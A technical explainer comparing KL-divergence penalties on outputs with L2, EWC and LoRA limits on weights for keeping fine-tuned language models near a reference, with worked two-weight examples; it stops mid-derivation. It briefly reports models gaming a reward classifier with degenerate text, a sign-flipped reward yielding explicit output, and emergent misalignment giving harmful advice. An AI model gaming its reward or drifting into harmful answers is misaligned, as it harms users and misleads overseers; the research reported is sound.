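# Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point: KL on outputs compared with L2, EWC and LoRA limits on weights

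## Background: why fine-tuning is held close to a reference model, and by what means

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned something useful. For example, a developer might train a conversational language model on a narrower task. The fine-tuned model should do the new task better and otherwise behave as it did before. Ordinary training works only towards the first aim, because the training signal comes only from the new task. Developers therefore often add a penalty or limit meant to keep the model close to the one it started from, called the reference model.

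Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They then tested the copies on six benchmarks unrelated to this training, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Copies trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, improved on the new task but got worse on the benchmarks, a loss known as forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark results. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and a score determines which become more likely, did about as well on the new task and kept their benchmark results nearly unchanged. The reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference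 model, so the training method alone can make a large difference to how much a model forgets.

Besides preventing forgetting, another reason to stay close to the starting model is that the reward may be reliable only near it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels. One experiment used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had been trained on ordinary reviews, which contained nothing like this text.

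Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers trained models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites the example of a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

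### The penalised objective

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, written θ. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This list of probabilities is the output distribution. To write an answer, the model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

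π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) · π(y2 | x, y1) · π(y3 | x, y1, y2) · …

The symbol π stands for the fine-tuned model and π0 for the reference model, whose weights are θ0. In supervised fine-tuning with a penalty, the developer minimises

task loss + λ · penalty,

and in reinforcement learning the developer maximises

reward − β · penalty.

The coefficient, λ or β, sets how strongly training penalises distance from the reference model. At zero there is no penalty, and at a very high value the model barely moves and learns little. A given value does not determine how far the model ends up from the reference, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they instead fixed a target distance and adjusted β by at most two per cent at each step, raising it when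 the model was too far away and lowering it when the model was too near.

Keeping a model close to its reference can hinder useful learning even when it prevents harmful changes. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a penalty on changes in the output distribution was effective against emergent misalignment, but the penalised model did poorly on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task whose correct answers differed considerably from the original model's likely answers. The penalty applied equally to harmful changes and to those the training was meant to produce.

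### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of change in an output distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) · ln( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ).

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it does not meet the formal requirements for a distance, though people often call it one. In particular, swapping P and Q can change its value.

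Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and "no" 0.01. After fine-tuning both stand at 0.5. Then

KL(π || π0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(π0 || π) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The upper line is the reverse KL, averaged over the new model's outputs. It is large because half of the new model's answers are ones the reference model almost never gave. The lower line is the forward KL, averaged over the reference model's outputs. It is smaller because the new model still gives the reference model's most common answer half the time.

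If the change had gone the other way, from an even split to 0.99 and 0.01, the two figures would swap. If the new model had started from an even split and stopped saying "no" entirely, the reverse KL would be only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs that were rare in the reference model and lightly for losing outputs that were common, and forward KL does the opposite.

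Reinforcement-learning penalties normally use reverse KL, since training already draws samples from the new model. Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL to measure how far their models had moved. The terms "forward" and "reverse" can be ambiguous, because Lambert also applies them to the divergence from an ideal target policy, which differs from the divergence from π0.

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a reverse KL of 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful sentiment, measured over continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the fine-tuned model's own continuations are, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the original. This large difference over a whole continuation accumulates from a modest average of roughly 0.4 nats per token.

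### Four ways to hold a model near its starting point

The KL penalty is the only one of the four common constraints that acts on outputs:

β · KL(π || π0), averaged over the training prompts.

The KL penalty penalizes the new model for outputs to which the reference model gives little probability. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to fine-tuning pre-trained sequence generators. Their networks generated melodies and strings that encode molecules, with a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) extended the method to open-ended conversation.

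In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which text people prefer. This combination is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied, to keep the model in the range where the reward is valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, qualities their human raters had not been asked to judge. The training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, applied a KL penalty at every token, which *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a guard against over-optimising the reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference model.

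The L2-to-initialisation penalty acts on the weights instead:

(α/2) · sum over all weights of (θi − θ0,i)².

The L2 penalty is the squared Euclidean distance between the new weights and the old, multiplied by a coefficient. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) named it L2-SP, for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They objected to the standard penalty, weight decay, because it pulls every weight towards zero, and so pulls a fine-tuned network away from what it has learned. Statisticians had shrunk estimates towards chosen values for decades, and Li and colleagues argued that the pre-trained weights were the sensible value to choose here. They tested image classifiers on new categories with few labelled examples, and every starting-point penalty they tried did better than weight decay. They sought to preserve the old knowledge in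 order to improve accuracy on the new task.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own coefficient:

(λ/2) · sum over all weights of Fi · (θi − θ0,i)².

EWC penalizes changes to a weight more heavily the more sensitive the outputs are to it. The factor Fi, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates that sensitivity. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind devised the method for networks that learn one task after another, and described it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compared the penalty to a spring whose stiffness varies from weight to weight. In one test, each task used handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Training on a second task without a penalty ruined performance on the first. A uniform L2 penalty protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the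 second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still performed well on the first.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, again found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, though new learning was slightly worse. Uniform L2 did poorly in the digit experiment but worked well for Li and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. Shuffling the pixels again requires quite different early layers, whereas a classifier of everyday objects needs little change to recognise dog breeds.

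Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has no penalty term at all. It restricts the form that a change can take:

W = W0 + BA.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed LoRA to save memory and storage. It freezes the original weight matrix W0 and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W0 and has at most a chosen rank r. A square matrix of width 12,288, the size they cite for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 update to it needs about 49,000 numbers. In one configuration, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the reference model. The formula does not limit how large BA can then become, and the case for LoRA as a way of staying close to the reference model rests on later use.

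These differences of origin matter when a constraint is reused for a new purpose, and so does whether it applies to outputs or weights. KL depends only on a model's outputs, so it has the same value for all weight settings that compute the same function. L2, EWC and LoRA constrain the weights, so what they permit depends on how the network is parameterized.

### What there is to preserve

"Behave as before" can mean at least three things, and a constraint may secure one of them while leaving another open.

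A KL penalty is normally measured on the training prompts, where the developer wants the model's behaviour to change by a limited amount and in the right way. The penalty can control only the size of that change. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs at OpenAI, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the reversed reward favoured it, and by the time the researchers woke up the model was writing nothing else. The penalty could only keep the language natural, and the researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

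People usually worry about how a fine-tuned model behaves on prompts outside its fine-tuning data, and nobody can list all of those prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT and ran its reinforcement-learning stage on about 31,000 customer prompts. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. The KL penalty tied the model to an intermediate version already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the comparison with GPT-3 does not show how much of the decline arose under the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the decline with a separate measure, mixing in training updates on the original pretraining text, which extended training beyond the customer prompts.

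Measurements on the training task can still help predict changes on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many runs and found that forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting on others. A simple curve explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in a toy image experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. They attributed the rest to noisy estimates, which is plausible. But they measured forgetting by benchmark performance, and a model can develop a rare and serious fault while keeping its benchmark scores.

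*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model's answer tends to be more misaligned when the prompt is closer to the bad training examples in the model's internal activations. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

The remaining thing one may want to keep is the model's activations, or representations, which are the intermediate vectors it computes between input and output. Two networks can agree on every output and still have different activations, since a later layer can undo what an earlier one has changed. This matters to anyone who reads or edits activations. Researchers have found a direction for an "evil" persona, for example, by averaging activations under a malicious system prompt and subtracting the average under a helpful one. A direction found in the reference model is useful in the fine-tuned model only if it still represents the same thing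 there. KL, L2-to-initialisation, EWC and LoRA do not measure activations, but some other methods penalise changes in them directly. Kaczér and colleagues tested one that compares the two models at every fifth layer.

After a training run, a developer may take a KL of a few nats, a small weight distance or a low-rank adapter as a sign that the model is still much the same. Does a small penalty value mean that little of what matters has changed?

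## Testing whether a penalty depends on how the weights are written

A small penalty value is good evidence that little has changed only if the value depends on what the model does. A weight distance also depends on how the weights are written, because many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. Which setting ends up in the file is partly an accident of training and later processing. A simple test of whether this matters for a given penalty is to rewrite the weights of the reference model, the fine-tuned model or both without changing any outputs, then compute the penalty again. If the value changes, part of it came from how the weights were written.

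### Reparameterisation and symmetry

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two ways of rewriting weights. A reparameterisation changes the coordinates through an invertible map ψ = φ(θ) from the old weights to the new ones, and the formula for the network changes to match, so the outputs stay the same. Examples include storing the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance, and weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction. A symmetry keeps the coordinates and the formula but moves to different weights that give the same outputs. Many papers use "reparameterisation" for both.

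A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference:

y = a · b · x + noise.

In the formula y = a · b · x + noise, x is the input, the average of x² is 1, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The weights affect the output only through their product ab. If we measure a in units ten times smaller, then a′ = 10a and the formula becomes y = a′ · b · x / 10 + noise. This is a reparameterisation. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) under the original formula is a symmetry, because the product ab is still 1.

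For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. Averaged over x, this gives

KL = ½ · (new product − old product)²,

and the forward and reverse directions agree. Fine-tuning that moves the product from 1 to 2 has a KL of 0.5 nats, whatever the individual weights were.

Squared L2 distance gives different answers for weights that compute the same function. From (1, 1), the nearest weights with a product of 2 are (√2, √2), at a squared distance of 2 · (√2 − 1)² ≈ 0.343. From (10, 0.1), which is the same function, raising b to about 0.2 is enough, and the squared distance is only 0.010. This is 34 times smaller for the same change in behaviour. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes no output, yet the squared distance is 9² + 0.9² ≈ 81.8.

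### Moves that leave a real network's outputs unchanged

Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the sum that the next layer receives. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry for any layer whose neurons share one activation function. The attention heads of a transformer can be reordered in the same way. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orderings.

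Whether weights can be rescaled without changing the function a network computes depends on the activation function. ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number c and dividing all the weights out of it by c therefore leaves the function unchanged. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues list only a change of sign. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that rescaling changes the function with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Many current language models use SwiGLU layers, in which one branch of the computation multiplies another. Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that these layers can be rescaled exactly by multiplying the "up" matrix by c, dividing the "down" matrix by c and leaving the gate unchanged.

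Normalisation layers add another freedom. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The matrix that follows multiplies each entry again, so the gains g can move into it:

W · (g ∘ x) = (W · diag(g)) · x,

where x is the normalised vector and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting every gain to 1 and storing W · diag(g) gives the same function, provided every matrix that reads the normalised vector receives the same treatment. Other moves around normalisation are only approximate. Scaling the weights in front of such a layer, for example, leaves its output almost the same but not quite, because the layer adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kim left normalisation moves out of the experiments for reasons of this kind.

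Attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, allows much more than rescaling. A head scores the match between tokens i and j by multiplying a query vector with a key vector:

(xi · WQ) · (xj · WK)ᵀ = xi · (WQ · WKᵀ) · xjᵀ.

The query and key weights affect a head's attention scores only through the product WQ · WKᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, replacing WQ with WQ · G and WK with WK · (G⁻¹)ᵀ doesn't change that product. The head's value and output matrices can be rewritten in the same way. For a head of width 128, G has 16,384 entries, and almost any choice of them makes G invertible.

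Some attention designs restrict the choice of G. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, so they must also share G. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under full-rank conditions and with heads in a fixed order, these shared maps give all the equivalent weights of the attention mechanism. Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, rules out most choices of G between queries and keys. Kim notes that multiplying by a single number remains exact.

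Engineers routinely make such moves when they compress models. Kim cites one method that evens out weight ranges across layers before quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), another that shifts scale from activations into weights, and a third that rotates internal vectors before deleting rows and columns. Unprocessed models are not perfectly balanced either. In eight public checkpoints, Kim found that balancing the paired attention matrices would take factors between 0.837 and 1.077. The two-weight example greatly exaggerates this imbalance, since going from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) takes a factor of ten. However, Kim's factors describe whole matrices, and individual weights can differ far more in how strongly they affect the outputs.

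### Why exact KL stays the same

None of these moves changes the exact KL divergence, because the weights enter the KL formula only through the output probabilities. Any two weight settings that give the same probabilities on every prompt therefore have the same KL divergence from the starting model. This includes a reparameterised model, which gives the same probabilities by construction.

KL is also unaffected by symmetries that nobody has catalogued. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron computing ReLU(a · x + b), which outputs zero for every x whether (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1). Neither reordering nor rescaling turns one setting into the other. KL can also compare two models with different architectures if they share a vocabulary, whereas a weight distance requires every weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other.

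Rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs leaves the KL penalty the same, but it can change the course of training. Gradient descent updates a and b rather than their product, and a step at a given learning rate changes ab in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so two runs with the same task and the same KL penalty start at speeds that differ fifty-fold. Kim measured the effect in 66 tests on attention layers of language classifiers. After a rescaling that left every predicted label the same, a gradient step changed the product of the paired matrices by roughly 10 to 23 times as much, to first order. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, all standard optimisers depend on how the weights are written.

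The KL also depends on the choice of prompts. Averaged over a set of prompts, it is zero for all weights that give the reference predictions on that set, including weights that give different predictions elsewhere. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) formally defines these sets of weights for any collection of data points. The sets can be large. If the example has a second input, so that the mean output is a · b · x + c · z, and z is zero in every training prompt, then c can take any value while the KL stays at zero. The change in c affects the output only on prompts where z is not zero.

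### From KL to the Fisher matrix

For small changes, a formula in the weights can approximate KL. Let Δ = θ − θ0 be the change in the weights. Let s be the gradient of ln π(y | x) with respect to the weights, taken at θ0, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives there. Then

ln π(y | x) ≈ ln π0(y | x) + Δᵀs + ½ · ΔᵀHΔ.

Forward KL is the average of ln π0 − ln π over the reference model's outputs. Writing E for that average,

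KL(π0 || π) ≈ −Δᵀ E[s] − ½ · Δᵀ E[H] Δ.

The probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to zero. It follows that E[s] = 0, and the first term vanishes. Differentiating once more gives E[H] = −E[ssᵀ]. What remains is

KL(π0 || π) ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, with F = E[ssᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over prompts and over outputs that the reference model generates. Reverse KL differs from forward KL only in the third- and higher-order terms.

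For the two-weight model, s is the noise multiplied by (b · x, a · x). F therefore has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab in the other two places. With a and b taken at the starting point, which serves as the anchor, the two Fisher costs are

full Fisher: ½ · (b · Δa + a · Δb)²,

diagonal Fisher: ½ · (b² · Δa² + a² · Δb²).

EWC uses only the diagonal of F, which is usually estimated rather than computed exactly. Roy and colleagues derive a closely related formula without mentioning KL. They show that for a small step Δ, the squared change in a network's outputs is Δᵀ · GGN · Δ, where GGN is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which they build from the derivatives of the outputs. With normal noise of variance 1, KL is half the squared output change, so F and GGN differ only in that F averages over data points and GGN sums over them.

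This table gives the penalty for several moves in the two-weight model. The Fisher columns include the factor ½, and the L2 column is the plain squared distance.

| Move | KL | Squared L2 | Diagonal Fisher | Full Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (√2, √2), product 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.172 | 0.343 |
| (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2), product 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), same function | 0 | 81.8 | 40.9 | 32.8 |
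| (1, 1) to (2, 0), product 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At (10, 0.1), the output is very sensitive to b, and both Fisher penalties account for this, but L2 does not. The full-Fisher penalty underestimates the KL for the move from (1, 1) to (√2, √2) because the step is too large for a second-order approximation. For a smaller step that raises the product from 1 to 1.1 by changing a and b equally, the full-Fisher penalty is 0.0048 and the KL is 0.0050.

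Even the full Fisher matrix gives a penalty of 32.8 to a move that leaves the model's output unchanged. The weights with a product of 1 form a curve, and the Fisher matrix at (1, 1) captures only the curve's direction at that point. It therefore gives zero penalty along the straight line tangent to the curve there. A short step along the curve, to (1.1, 0.909), stays close to this line and has a full-Fisher penalty of 0.00004, against 0.009 for the diagonal version. Further along, the curve bends away from the line and the penalty rises. The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The point (2, 0) lies on the line, so its full-Fisher penalty is zero, but the model's output no longer depends on its input.

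Roy and colleagues use this geometry to explain why the Laplace approximation, a method for estimating a trained network's uncertainty, often produces networks that fit their own training data badly. The method draws new weights from a bell curve that is wide in every direction the data leave unconstrained. They argue that the draws go in straight lines, while the sets of equivalent weights are curved. The misfit became less severe as they added training data, which leaves fewer directions unconstrained. They studied Bayesian inference and did not test fine-tuning, but a full-Fisher penalty would leave a model just as free to move in the same directions.

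### Which rewritings each measure tolerates

Now rewrite both models in new coordinates and recompute F there. If the new weights are Jθ, for some invertible matrix J, then Δ becomes JΔ and F becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀFJ⁻¹. The factors cancel:

(JΔ)ᵀ · (J⁻¹)ᵀFJ⁻¹ · (JΔ) = ΔᵀFΔ.

The full-Fisher penalty is therefore the same in all linear coordinate systems. The L2 penalty has no matrix to compensate for the change of coordinates, so it stays the same only when J preserves lengths, as rotations, reflections and reorderings do. For example, replacing a with a′ = 10a increases the squared distance between the points (1, 1) and (√2, √2) from 0.343 to 17.3.

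Changing a weight's units does not change the diagonal Fisher penalty. The squared change in a′ is 100 times the squared change in a, but the Fisher entry is 100 times smaller, so the penalty stays at 0.172. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the weights are u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, raises the penalty for the same step to 0.343. In the original coordinates, all four entries of F at (1, 1) are ones, and keeping only the diagonal discards half of them. In the rotated coordinates, the only non-zero entry of F is a 2 on the diagonal, so nothing is lost. One of Kim's tests agrees with the result for units. Rescaling had changed which attention heads ranked highest by raw gradient size, and normalising the gradients by a diagonal Fisher estimate restored the original top three.

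A nonlinear change of coordinates alters even the full-Fisher cost. If the weights are written as ln a and ln b, the cost of moving from (a, b) = (1, 1) to (√2, √2) falls from 0.343 to 0.240. The cost of the symmetry move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), which leaves the product ab unchanged, falls from 32.8 to zero because weights with the same product lie on a straight line in log coordinates. KL remains 0.5 for the first move and 0 for the second.

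LoRA limits the rank of the change in a weight matrix. Multiplying the old and new matrices by the same invertible matrix, on the left or on the right, does not alter the rank of their difference. Reordering neurons, rescaling them and changing the query–key basis are all of this form. Moving individual entries around inside the matrix is not. A 2×2 matrix with its two ones on the diagonal has rank 2, and with both ones in the top row it has rank 1. In the two-weight model each weight is a 1×1 matrix, so a limit of rank 1 excludes nothing. (The adapter's factors B and A have a rescaling freedom of their own, which leaves BA unchanged.)

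| Measure | Value stays the same under | A change that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 distance | rotations, reflections, reorderings | different units for one weight |
| Diagonal Fisher | separate scaling of each weight | a rotation |
| Full Fisher | every invertible linear change | taking logarithms of the weights |
| KL divergence | every invertible change | none |
| LoRA rank | invertible linear maps on either side of the matrix | rearranging entries within the matrix |

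The table also applies to a linear symmetry, provided the reference and fine-tuned models are transformed in the same way. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 in both models changes their weights from (1, 1) and (√2, √2) to (10, 0.1) and (14.1, 0.141). Both Fisher penalties stay the same, but the squared L2 distance rises from 0.343 to 17.2.

Changing how only the fine-tuned model's weights are written is a stricter test, and KL is the only measure in the table that passes it in general. LoRA's limit fails it too. Shifting every neuron in a layer of width h one place along, together with its weights, changes no output, but the difference from the original matrix can have rank h − 1. A rank-16 adapter could not express that difference in a layer of ordinary size.

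To run the test on a real checkpoint, one can follow Kim in first rewriting a copy of the model, then comparing its outputs with the original's on a fixed set of inputs. The measure should be recomputed only if the outputs agree to within numerical error, because otherwise the comparison is void. In Kim's experiments, numerical error changed none of the classifiers' labels and, in the worst case among the language models, about 0.05 per cent of next-token choices.

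Kim tested gradient-based rankings for pruning (deleting parts of a network), not penalties, but one result shows how much a coordinate-dependent number can matter when someone acts on it. Two copies of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions. Kim ranked each copy's attention heads by gradient size and deleted the lowest 22, and the two sets of deleted heads differed by four. One pruned copy then scored 94.84 per cent and the other 50.92, which is close to guessing.

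### The precedent: flat minima

Researchers had a similar argument over why trained networks do well on new data. A popular hypothesis was that good solutions are flat, meaning that the training loss stays low in a wide region around them. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that flatness depends on how the weights are written.

If the correct product in the two-weight model is 1, the training loss is ½ · (ab − 1)² plus a constant, and its greatest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the second minimum is about fifty times sharper by this measure, even though both give the same function and do equally well on new data. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network any minimum with some curvature has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of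 the low-loss region instead makes every minimum infinitely flat, unless a whole layer is zero, because the region extends infinitely along the equivalent weights. Dinh and colleagues also treated reparameterisation as a separate case, and found that a change of coordinates can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than others. They suspected that the confusion came from early arguments for flat minima, which relied on KL divergence, a quantity that, unlike flatness, doesn't depend on the choice of parameters.

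"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" argues that flatness cannot explain why some minima perform better unless one first fixes and justifies the coordinates for the weights. The paper does not deny that the flat minima found by ordinary training tend to do better.

One response is to repair the measure. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) multiplied the curvature of each layer by the squared size of its weights. In the two-weight model, the corrected curvature is 1 for each weight at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). They trained many copies of a small image classifier and then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. The plain curvature measures lost most of their correlation with performance on new images, while the corrected ones kept theirs, which was as high as 0.91. Any repair of this sort works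 only for the symmetries it was designed to handle. This one handles the rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons, for which Petzka and colleagues had to define further measures.

Kristiadi and colleagues replied more generally that a weight-space measure is invariant under reparameterisation if its metric changes along with the coordinates. This holds for any metric, not only the Fisher matrix. Every length in weight space depends on a metric, a matrix that converts a change in the weights into a distance. For ordinary L2 it is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the identity does nothing, so people leave it out and then forget to transform it. When a′ = 10a replaces a, the identity should become a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1. With that correction, the squared distance is 0.343 again, not 17.3.

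Kristiadi and colleagues also computed a Bayesian score for comparing models without the correction, using one trained network first in ordinary coordinates and then with weight normalisation. The score fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the network and its training loss had not changed.

The reply is correct, and tracking the metric does keep the figure of 0.343 the same in every coordinate system. But this makes L2 consistent without making it meaningful, because it gives no reason to use the identity as the metric in the original coordinates. It also doesn't deal with symmetries, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinate system, and transforming the metric leaves them 81.8 apart.

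The Fisher matrix seems a principled choice of metric because it comes from the model's outputs. In large networks, it assigns zero length to some directions in weight space, so it is not strictly a metric. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix. In a penalty, this adds a weak L2 term, which, like any L2 term, depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

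### What follows for a penalty with a fixed anchor

A fine-tuned model cannot escape an L2-to-initialisation penalty by rescaling its weights, because the penalty measures distance from a fixed anchor, θ0, and rescaling increases that distance. The flat-minima argument therefore does not carry straight over to fine-tuning. Dinh and colleagues could move a network freely among equivalent weights because flatness measures do not depend on where the network started. A model anchored at (1, 1) would have to move a squared distance of 81.8 to reach (10, 0.1), where the output is far more sensitive to b, whereas doubling the product directly requires a squared distance of 0.343.

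L2 penalizes weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and it penalizes changes in sensitive directions too little for their effect. Suppose the new task calls for a product ab of 2, with a task loss of ½ · (ab − 2)² and an L2 penalty of ½ times the squared distance from the anchor. With the anchor at (1, 1), the best compromise has a product of 1.75. With the anchor at (10, 0.1), it has a product of 1.99, so the penalty has almost no effect, even though the starting function, the task and the coefficient are the same. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives a product of 1.5 from either anchor.

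A developer who has tuned an L2 coefficient on one checkpoint may therefore have to tune it again for a rescaled version, even though the two models give the same answer to every prompt.

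## Computing the KL penalty, and ways the measured value goes wrong

Developers almost never compute exact KL for whole answers, because the sum runs over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T answers of length T. Training code instead estimates KL from a sample of generated answers. The estimate depends on how the code generates those answers, and it can be negative, although true KL never is.

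### Reference, prompts and direction

A developer first has to choose the reference model. According to Lambert, this is usually the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. KL is zero at the chosen model, so the penalty does not measure changes made before that point.

The prompts used to measure KL usually come from the current training batch, so KL can rise from one step to the next merely because the new prompts call for longer answers. Measuring KL on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals avoids this, and the set can include prompts unrelated to the training task.

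For forward KL, the reference model has to generate the answers, and because it is frozen, one batch can be reused for the whole run. Forward KL is worth measuring alongside the usual reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments in which a larger β greatly reduced reverse KL over 100 further training steps but did much less to limit forward KL. A low reverse KL is therefore weak evidence that the model still gives all the reference model's common answers.

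Lambert shows the calculation in a few lines of code. The new model generates an answer. Both models then process the finished text, and the code looks up the log-probability each model gave to every token. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the new model's and adding up the differences gives one estimate of the reverse KL.

### From tokens to whole answers

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

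ln( π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) = sum over t of ln( π(yt | x, y<t) / π0(yt | x, y<t) ),

where y<t stands for the tokens before position t. Reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over the new model's answers. On the right-hand side, we can hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over yt alone. That inner average is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Hence

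sequence KL = average over answers from π of ( sum over t of the token KL at position t ).

Suppose every answer has two tokens, each either A or B. For the first token, the new model gives A and B probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the reference model gives them (0.9, 0.1), so the reverse KL is 0.511 nats. After A, the two models agree. After B, the new model has (0.9, 0.1) and the reference model has (0.5, 0.5), so the reverse KL is 0.368 nats. The new model chooses B half the time, so the sequence KL is 0.511 + 0.5 · 0.368 ≈ 0.695 nats. Sampling the first token from the reference model instead would produce B only a tenth of the time and give a total of 0.548 nats, which is not the KL divergence in either direction.

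A log may show this total or its average per token, so advice about KL values depends on which is meant. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, its library for reinforcement learning on language models, recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10. Its sample settings allow answers of at most 32 tokens. If the range refers to the total per answer, 10 nats is about 0.3 nats per token for a 32-token answer, but only 0.001 for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

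### Schulman's estimators

Take one token y drawn from the new model, and let r = π0(y) / π(y). The two common estimators of reverse KL, both from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, are

k1 = −ln r,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The k1 estimator is simply the log-ratio from the definition of KL. The extra r − 1 in k3 doesn't change the average, because r averages 1 under the new model:

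sum over y of π(y) · π0(y) / π(y) = sum over y of π0(y) = 1.

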